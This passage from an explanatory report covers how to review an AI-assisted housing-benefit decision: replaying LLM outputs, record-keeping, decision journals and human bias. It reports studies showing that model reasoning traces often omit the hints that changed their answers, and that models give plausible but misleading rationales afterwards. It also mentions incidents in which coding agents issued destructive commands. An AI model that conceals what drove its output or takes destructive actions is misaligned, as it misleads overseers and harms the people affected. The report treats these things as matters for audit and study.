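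The server can affect the output through rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference determines which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

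Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by asking a large open model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were the same. The change makes the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

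*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the responses, most of all in models that write long reasoning first. An organisation that runs its own model should therefore log the hardware. One that rents a model usually can't control any of this. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee identical outputs and that Anthropic's documentation warns users of differences even at temperature zero. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes a lower-overhead fix, which holds the batch size constant and protects only the requests that need to be reproducible.

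*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these small numerical differences matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and barely affect those near 0 or 1. A model that almost always includes the letter will therefore probably keep including it, but a borderline choice can change.

A reviewer should therefore repeat the run many times and report a rate. Suppose the council sends the stored summary request to the same model version 200 times, with the same settings, and 46 of the summaries omit the letter. The omission rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 29%, so the omission was not a rare event for this file.

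A single replay would probably have misled the council. If the model omits the letter 23% of the time, one replay has a 77% chance of including it, and three replays have a 46% chance (0.77³) of all including it. Someone might then conclude that the model works properly and the original log is mistaken. Even twenty replays with no omissions would be compatible with a true omission rate of up to 14%.

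The report of a replay should give the count, the percentage, the date, the model version, the settings and what counted as an omission. The result "46 of 200" applies only to this file, so the council would have to replay many files to learn how often summaries omit letters in general. It can also replay the request with one thing changed and compare the two rates to help estimate causes.

Replaying a case requires the original model to still be available. If the provider has withdrawn it by the time the tenant complains, the council has only the original entry to rely on, because a replay on the model's successor is evidence only about the successor. A council that runs an open model can keep a copy, while one that rents a model can ask in the contract for notice of withdrawal and use the notice period to replay a sample of stored cases, particularly disputed ones.

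### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The council can use it to learn why the model left out the letter only if the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what influenced the answer.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint, such as a remark that a user favours one of the answers. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how many traces acknowledge it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged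 from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the visible answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap. The gap is a reason for a record to state whether it holds the trace or the explanation shown to the user. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because a keyword can appear in a trace without any statement that the hint mattered. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

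*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to testing traces with planted hints and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point, since a trace may leave out one influence and still contain steps that shaped the answer. But in an incident review, the omitted influence can be what people are looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found traces that omitted important parts of a decision even without planted hints.

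How much a trace matters seems to depend on the task. According to the research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer, while at other times the model has reached its answer long before the trace ends. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether inserting errors into traces changed what followed, and likewise concludes that a trace's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task. Summarising a housing file probably needs few written steps, so its trace may have little effect on the summary.

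A model's stated reason can sometimes be tested. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. He then added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three designs, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length. He found no reliable difference in the other two. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. A reviewer can catch such errors by comparing the explanation with the stored input. For example, if the model wrote that the file held no newer address, the reviewer could see from document 12 that this was false.

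Asking the model afterwards provides even weaker evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and that they may offer a coherent but misleading rationale for a wrong answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and had to explain themselves after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model's explanations referred to stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better treated as plausible text than as a readout of the process, even though they read like candid confessions. The council would be in a worse position because it would be asking seven months later, and possibly asking a different model.

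There is also good evidence that explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a heart patient, and had other models predict the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

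(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the result is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their explanations were more helpful than those written by other models, including stronger ones. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. However, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not swerve because it followed a principle of taking no active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

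This is consistent with the hint experiments, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case. A reviewer can use the explanation to form hypotheses and then test them by replay.

A record should therefore keep such text in its own field, labelled as model output, and never enter it as the reason for the decision. The label should give the kind of text, the model version and when the model produced it.

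| Text | Label in the record |
|---|---|
| Trace written before the output | "Reasoning trace, untested" |
| Explanation given with the output | "Model's explanation, untested" |
| Answer to a later question | "Later explanation, untested", with the question, the date and what the model was shown |

The label "untested" can change to "contradicted by the input" when the stored request contradicts the text. If altering the stated factor in replays changes the output, the label can become "supported by replay", with both rates shown beside it.

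## Recording what each person saw, judged and decided

When the tenant's complaint arrives, the council can ask the caseworker why he accepted the recommendation, as is normal in a review. But he has handled many other claims in the seven months since the decision, and he now knows that this one went wrong. Even an honest answer may differ from what he would have said on the day.

### Why asking later is not enough

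*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports experiments in which students read a short account of an event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

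Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory gave much more weight to British officers learning caution after early defeats than those who had read of a Gurkha victory. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known.

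FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work, from 2021, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), so the bias is probably real, but it isn't safe to assume that it is always 10.8 points. In the benefits case, the letter will look like the obvious thing to check once everyone knows about the wrong address, but on the day it was document 12 of 17.

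*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turns out well, even if it was equally sound either way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. In the later experiments, students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but counted them anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

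Baron and Hershey accept that it is often reasonable to consider the outcome. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. This is a good reason to keep records, because a reviewer who can read what the caseworker knew has less need to guess it from the result.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked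 why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of these trials. In many of the others, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called *choice blindness*.

Someone's housing matters more than a choice of stockings or faces, and a caseworker deciding on it may pay more attention. But *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with AI summaries. Its 278 participants judged products from customer reviews and an AI summary. They said they found the reviews more helpful, yet they often underestimated how much the summary had moved their opinion. So a reason written down on the day can also be mistaken, though it has the advantage that the writer didn't yet know how the case would end.

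### Keeping a decision journal

A *decision journal* is a note a person writes before the outcome is known, recording what they decided, why, and how confident they were. Five fields cover most of what a reviewer will need.

The entry first lists the options the person considered. "Stop or continue" leaves out the option of continuing to pay while someone checks the address. The entry then gives the grounds, which are the facts the person relied on, each with the document it came from. If the recommendation was the only ground, the entry should record that.

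Each person should record their confidence as the probability of something that can be checked later, for example "70% that a full check would find she isn't entitled". Phrases like "fairly sure" mean different things to different people, and nobody can score them.

The fourth field, "what would change my mind", lists evidence that would reverse the decision, which gives the supervisor something specific to look for. The last field, "what I did not check", may be the most useful in a review, though people will be tempted to leave it blank because filling it in looks like admitting a fault. Without it, an entry that doesn't mention a letter could mean either that the caseworker found no letter or that he never looked.

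The person should write the entry after reaching a view and before the decision takes effect. The software should add the time and an identifier that links the entry to the other records of the case. If the person remembers something later, they should add a new dated entry without changing the old one. An entry written after a complaint arrives has the same weaknesses as an interview.

### Scoring the entries

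The *Brier score* measures how close a person's probabilities were to what happened. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a caseworker records the probability that each of ten claimants is not entitled to benefits, and a colleague who hasn't seen these probabilities later checks each file in full.

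| Entry | Probability of "not entitled" | Result of the full check | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Not entitled | 0.01 |
| 2 | 20% | Entitled | 0.04 |
| 3 | 90% | Entitled | 0.81 |
| 4 | 70% | Not entitled | 0.09 |
| 5 | 90% | Not entitled | 0.01 |
| 6 | 70% | Entitled | 0.49 |
| 7 | 90% | Entitled | 0.81 |
| 8 | 20% | Entitled | 0.04 |
| 9 | 90% | Not entitled | 0.01 |
| 10 | 70% | Not entitled | 0.09 |

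The squares add up to 2.40, so the score is 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. Entries 3 and 7 account for two-thirds of the total, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. The caseworker said 90% five times and was right three times. If he had said 60% in those five entries, his score would have been 0.195.

Ten entries are too few to judge anyone. Someone whose 90% forecasts are right nine times out of ten in the long run would still get three or fewer out of five right about 8% of the time. The council should check a random sample of both stopped and continued claims. If it checks only the claims that lead to complaints, it will find mostly wrong stops and learn nothing about the claims that the caseworker allowed to continue.

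The Brier score also doesn't measure whether the decision was right. A caseworker who is 60% sure that a tenant isn't entitled to rent money may be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong to stop the payments before checking.

### Do journals improve decisions?

There is very little direct evidence that decision journals help. People who recommend them mostly rely on research about related practices, such as forecasting. A council that introduces them should treat this as an experiment and compare teams that keep journals with teams that don't.

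There is better evidence that notes made at the time help people who later study the decisions. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. One member writes notes in a shared document while the team talks. For about half of the 4,681 children in the trial, chosen at random, the team could also see a risk score.

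Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Their notes also suggested that the score had turned the discussion towards information it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because all the teams took notes, the trial can't show whether note-taking helped.

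Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing the scoring part of a journal. In a series sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers gave probabilities for political events and the organisers calculated their Brier scores. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. The volunteers eventually found out what had happened, which caseworkers usually don't, so training might help caseworkers much less without the later file checks.

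Who will read the journal also matters. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. The reader should be well informed and interested in how they reached it, and they shouldn't be able to guess the reader's views. If people know what the reader wants to hear, they tend to say it. For example, caseworkers are likely to find reasons for stopping claims if their council has just announced a target for stopping more of them.

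The same review found that people generally reason better when they answer for their process than when they answer for the outcome. But in a later tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, those who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their method, and the gap grew over the ten months. Those who answered for their method were more useful to others, because they shared knowledge more effectively. It therefore makes sense for someone reviewing one case, where the result depends too much on luck, to ask how the caseworker decided, and for the council to look at accuracy over hundreds of cases.

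### Recording a view before the AI's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The caseworker may have made both errors, accepting a wrong recommendation and missing a letter that the summary left out.

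Training does not reliably prevent this. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others.

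Experienced people can also be misled by AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop may be larger than in ordinary work.

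Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, got a much lower figure with a different measure. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time, experts abandoned a correct initial assessment because of wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

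Rosbach and colleagues could count these cases only because they had recorded an unaided estimate first. Without that record, a wrong final answer might equally have been the expert's own mistake. Similarly, the caseworker's acceptance alone doesn't show how much the recommendation contributed to his decision. It contributed little if he would have stopped the benefit anyway, but a great deal if he would have let it continue.

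The solution is to record the person's own view, then show the recommendation, and then record the final view. When both views and the advice are numbers on the same scale, a reviewer can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final view − first view) ÷ (advice − first view)

If a caseworker first puts the chance of an error in a claim at 20%, the AI system puts it at 80% and the caseworker ends at 65%, the weight is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, because he moved three-quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while family doctors using an AI system to assess cancer risk moved 54%. The formula doesn't work if the first view and the advice are identical. It also can't use the tenant's score of 83, which is not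 a probability, so in that case the council can only record whether the decision changed.

The first entry should include how confident the person was in their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI system. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the system's answer (odds ratio 0.58). This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that a change of mind deserves a closer look when the person was 95% confident in their first answer than when they were 55% confident.

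It is unclear whether people make better decisions when they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), is less encouraging. It assigned 70 doctors to see an AI system's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% when they had used only conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

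So the effect on accuracy probably depends on how good the AI is. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it was usually sensible. Having doctors answer before they saw the AI's opinion still produced a much better record. In that group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the opinion and fell in 12. The researchers couldn't have made this comparison in the other group.

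In the trial, doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they appear from the transcripts to have influenced it. The council should therefore store the caseworker's first view where the AI system cannot read it.

In the benefits case, a caseworker who reads the AI summary before recording "my own view" has also already been influenced by one AI system. In the shopping experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, the summary influenced people much more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, so reading the original material second can still correct a first impression. A caseworker can't read 17 documents for every claim, but the screen could begin with a dated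 list of everything received since the last decision, which would have included the letter of 9 January. Even then, the caseworker would know that the claim was in his queue because a model had flagged it, so his first view would not be wholly independent.

The final step should take the same effort whether the person accepts or overrides the AI's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written explanation, a high acceptance rate may only show that people are busy.

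### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An older case shows what an organisation can learn if it stores what its staff saw. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high risk that the child would be removed from home, it also labelled the report "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

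The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong inputs into the model. For example, database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from corrected data. Most were the same or close, but the others let the researchers see what happened when workers were shown a wrong score.

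Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode fewer than half of the wrong labels. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits supported these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the families it investigated whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated in this range.

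De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call, could look up the original data, and had learned the job before the tool existed, but they could not test these explanations. An investigation after a wrong label isn't necessarily a mistake, because the call itself may have justified it.

The study relied on the county's record of the displayed scores. The researchers could recalculate what the scores should have been, but they could not recreate the faulty ones. If the county had overwritten the faulty scores with corrected ones, nobody would have known which workers had seen a wrong number. The study also couldn't show why an individual worker overrode a score, because it had only the decisions; journal entries would have helped explain them.

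### What interface data can and cannot show

A caseworker's software can record which pages he opened, how long he had them open, and what he clicked. These *interface data* require no effort from him and don't depend on his memory. They are most reliable for ruling things out. If the log covers every way of opening the file and shows that nobody opened a particular letter that day, the caseworker didn't read it on his screen that day. He might still have known about it from a phone call, a printout or an earlier visit to the file.

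Time on a page similarly helps show how much someone could have read. People read at roughly 240 words a minute, so the 240-word summary would have taken about a minute to read in full. In 40 seconds the caseworker could have skimmed it, but not also read the 17 documents. Everett and colleagues used time this way in their trial, treating a doctor's last case as unfinished if the doctor had spent less than 30 seconds on it.

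The opposite inference, that a caseworker read a document because he opened it, is much weaker. The document may have been open for ten minutes while he was on the phone. Neither scrolling to the end nor clicking "I have read the file" proves that he read and understood it. A short viewing time doesn't prove carelessness either, since an experienced caseworker may recognise a simple claim in seconds.

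Interface data are therefore best combined with the journal. In the Colorado trial, a team could have looked at the score and forgotten to write it down, so Grimon and Mills regard 73% as a probable underestimate. A log of when the score was on screen would have shown whether this happened. A log could also show that the caseworker opened the letter and then accepted the recommendation, but only his journal entry could explain why.

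### The caseworker's entry

The council recorded that he accepted the recommendation in 40 seconds. The right-hand column of the table gives the entry he could have written if the screen had shown him the list of documents before the recommendation.

| Field | As it was | As it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Recommendation accepted | Run 5512, step 4 |
| What I saw first | Blank | List of 17 documents; opened the claim form and document 12, a letter received on 9 January |
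| Options | Blank | Stop; continue; continue while someone checks the address |
| First view and confidence | Blank | Continue. 15% that she isn't entitled |
| Grounds | Blank | The letter corrects her address. I found no other change |
| What would change my mind | Blank | Evidence that she has left the corrected address |
| What I did not check | Blank | The other 15 documents; whether anyone updated the address record |
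| Advice shown | Stop; score of 83 | Stop; score of 83 |
| Final view and confidence | Stop | Continue, and ask which address the model used. 20% |

Even a competent caseworker might not have written the right-hand column, and to assume otherwise would be hindsight bias. The caseworker might have opened a different document, or read the letter and missed its importance. Even so, an honest entry such as "did not open the file" would have let the supervisor take the claim out of the batch, and the council would now know that the letter played no part in his decision.

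### Cost, box-ticking and intuition

The obvious objection is time. Suppose a caseworker decides 50 claims a day and a full entry takes four minutes. That is 200 minutes of writing, which no council could afford. For high-volume work, three lines are enough:

1. My view before the recommendation, with a percentage.
2. The main fact behind it, and the document it comes from.
3. What I did not check.

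The software can fill in the identifier, the advice, the final decision and the times. At 30 seconds each, 50 entries take 25 minutes. If the council asks for entries only when a payment stops, and ten payments do, they take five minutes. The council should also ask for entries on a random sample of the other claims, because otherwise it can't score the decisions to continue. Sampling one in ten of the remaining 40 adds two minutes. Every version still requires one click and a number for each claim, because the software has to ask for the first view before anyone knows whether the payment will stop.

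A supervisor who approves 25 claims at once can write one entry for the batch, as long as it lists the claims she opened. An entry showing that she opened 3 of the 25 is more useful than a separate signature on each claim.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. After a few weeks, people may paste the same sentence into every entry. Asking for the name of a document makes this more difficult, and a manager can count identical entries or compare a sample with the interface data. Whether anyone reads the entries probably matters more. People have some reason to write them properly if their team discusses a handful each month, but if managers use them mainly for discipline, staff will soon leave "what I did not check" blank.

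There is also some evidence that explaining a judgment can make it worse. In an experiment that Wilson and Schooler published in 1991, students tasted five strawberry jams. Those who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with experts (a correlation of 0.55). Those who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). They may have chosen reasons that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

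Deciding whether someone is entitled to housing benefit differs from tasting jam because it depends on documents and rules that a person can cite. But experienced staff do notice things they can't immediately explain. The caseworker should therefore enter his view in the journal before his grounds, and should be allowed to give "something about the dates looks wrong" as a ground. He can mark such entries as hunches. After a few hundred file checks, the council could compare their Brier score with that of his other entries to find out how good his hunches are.

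## Writing one record of the decision

Even if the council had complete logs and an honest journal entry from the caseworker, a reviewer would still have to infer the ground on which the council stopped the benefit and what the stop was supposed to mean. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule someone applied, to which material and with what limits.

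One likely cause is that organisations keep records mainly for other purposes. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve performance, and 65% said it kept them to check that the system worked or to find faults. Such records can show that a program ran correctly without showing who allowed it to act.

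Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, found this gap in six common formats for logging AI agents. Using one worked example of each, he could recover the agent's action from all six, but the policy behind it from only three and the agent's reasoning from none. The examples were made by hand, so they don't show what companies keep in practice. But Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, reports the same pattern in public accounts of three incidents in which coding agents issued destructive commands. The accounts identified the agent and what it did, but not the policy that authorised it. He calls it the "container fallacy" to assume that a log must hold the answer because the log exists.

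When the middle step is missing, people read too much into the outcome. In one of Brandes's examples, they assume that an image a company has "released" is cleared for any use. In the benefits case, another department might see "stopped after risk review" and treat the tenant as a suspected fraudster.

Software teams use a forerunner of the decision record called an *architecture decision record*. Michael Nygard described it in 2011 as a short document that gives a design decision, its context, its status and its consequences. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and keeps the old one. But because the team is deciding about its own work, the format has no place for what a tenant who loses her benefit needs to know: who had authority, which rule applied, how far the decision reaches and how someone outside the team can challenge it.

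### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes's format is for an *unsettled claim*, an assertion that something should have a certain status. Such a claim can't be decided by inspecting the thing or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. In the benefits case, the claim is that the tenant isn't entitled to housing benefit.

A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to *explain* why the council stopped the benefit, *bound* the decision (tell what they may and may not conclude from it), *re-derive* it by repeating its steps or see why that is impossible, and *challenge* it. Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it allows all this and is also true.

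He derives ten questions from these uses. The table lists the answers that an honest record of 2 March could have contained for the council's decision, assuming the caseworker read only the recommendation and the summary. The review desk and the wording of the rule are made up.

| Question | Needed to | Answer in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | That the tenant is not entitled. The filter recommended a stop after the vendor's model scored the claim 83 |
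| 2. Why was this not already settled? | Explain, bound | A high score is a reason to check a claim. It does not show that the tenant is not entitled |
| 3. On what material did they decide? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The score (run 5512, step 1), based on an address record from August; a summary of 17 documents (step 3). Nobody opened the documents |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The caseworker accepted the recommendation; the supervisor approved it in a batch of 25 |
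| 5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | "Stop a payment only if evidence shows that the claimant is not entitled." The caseworker took the score as evidence and saw nothing against it in the summary |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Benefit stopped from 2 March, for this claim only, until the council changes the decision |
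| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the tenant lied, committed fraud or owes back earlier payments |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The address record is correct, and nothing in the file contradicts it |
| 9. Can someone re-derive it? | Re-derive | The score, yes. The summary may vary between runs, and nobody can repeat the caseworker's judgment |
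| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | If any fact is wrong, the tenant can write to the review desk, where an officer new to the claim will examine it |

Brandes justifies each question with a *removal test*, deleting its answer from the ten and checking whether any of the four uses fails. Without answer 7, a reader could still explain, repeat and challenge the stop, but couldn't tell whether it amounted to a finding of fraud. Without answer 8, a colleague who later corrected the address record might not realise that the stop had lost its basis. The test gives a reason to keep each question, but Brandes acknowledges that it doesn't prove ten are enough. He also hasn't tested whether people who read such records do better at the four uses.

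The table records this bad decision well. A reviewer who had never met the caseworker could see from it that a score had replaced evidence, that the stop depended on an address from August, and that nobody had opened the file. The obvious next step would be to open the file, where the letter is document 12.

As with a journal entry, the council would have to write the record when it made the decision, because a reader couldn't tell a later record from a rationalisation. Brandes's software therefore flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision. US courts follow a similar principle when they review a public agency's action. They consider the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones.

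### What software can check

Brandes separates four properties of a record that people easily confuse.

*Conformance* means the record has the right form. Software can check this, for example by looking for empty fields or for evidence dated after the decision. *Adequacy* means the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which only a reader can judge. *Fidelity* means the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it describes can be wrong, as in the table above.

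He used a format he had written earlier, the Disposition Record Kernel, to test how many defects software can catch. The format is a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the values they may hold. He wrote three synthetic records, about a disputed label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a clinical trial registry. He then made 164 variants, each with a single defect.

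| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that subject deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record in conflict | 30 | 0 |

He designed three more checks to catch the remaining 113, and they caught all of them. Because he chose both the defects and the checks, the totals don't show how often validation would catch faults in real records. A more informative result is that the schema accepted a record with all 19 answer fields blank.

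Two other constructed records passed every check. In one, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement, and only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written would reveal the change. Real data is falsified too, according to one of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents, who described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. In the other record, a system had applied a rule about changes made after a trial began to a change made before it began. That record was true and listed both the rule and the dates, so anyone who repeated the step would find the mistake.

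A casework system that refused to close a claim until someone had filled in all ten boxes would therefore secure conformance and nothing more.

### Formula answers

Staff who have to fill in a box can always enter boilerplate. This happened even in the five example records that Brandes distributed with his schema. All five passed his checks, but they came from a template, so the record of a dispute about a label listed the same route of challenge as the record of a software approval.

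Online platforms provide evidence on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and to send those reasons to a public database. In November 2026 it listed more than 4.7 billion statements. Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with his ten questions:

- The format covers four questions in full: the material, who decided, the rule and the resulting status.
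- It covers two in part: what someone asserted, and what the decision does not establish.
- It has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it.

The Act requires platforms to tell the affected user how to challenge a restriction, so the user's copy should contain information that the public record lacks.

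Brandes then examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, drawn in random order; 23 were from the same day. The format has a field for why the content falls under the rule, but in 18 statements no free text gave a reason. A stricter reading raised that number to 24, so the result depends heavily on how the text is read. Only two statements touched on any of the four questions for which the format has no field. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder repeated the work.

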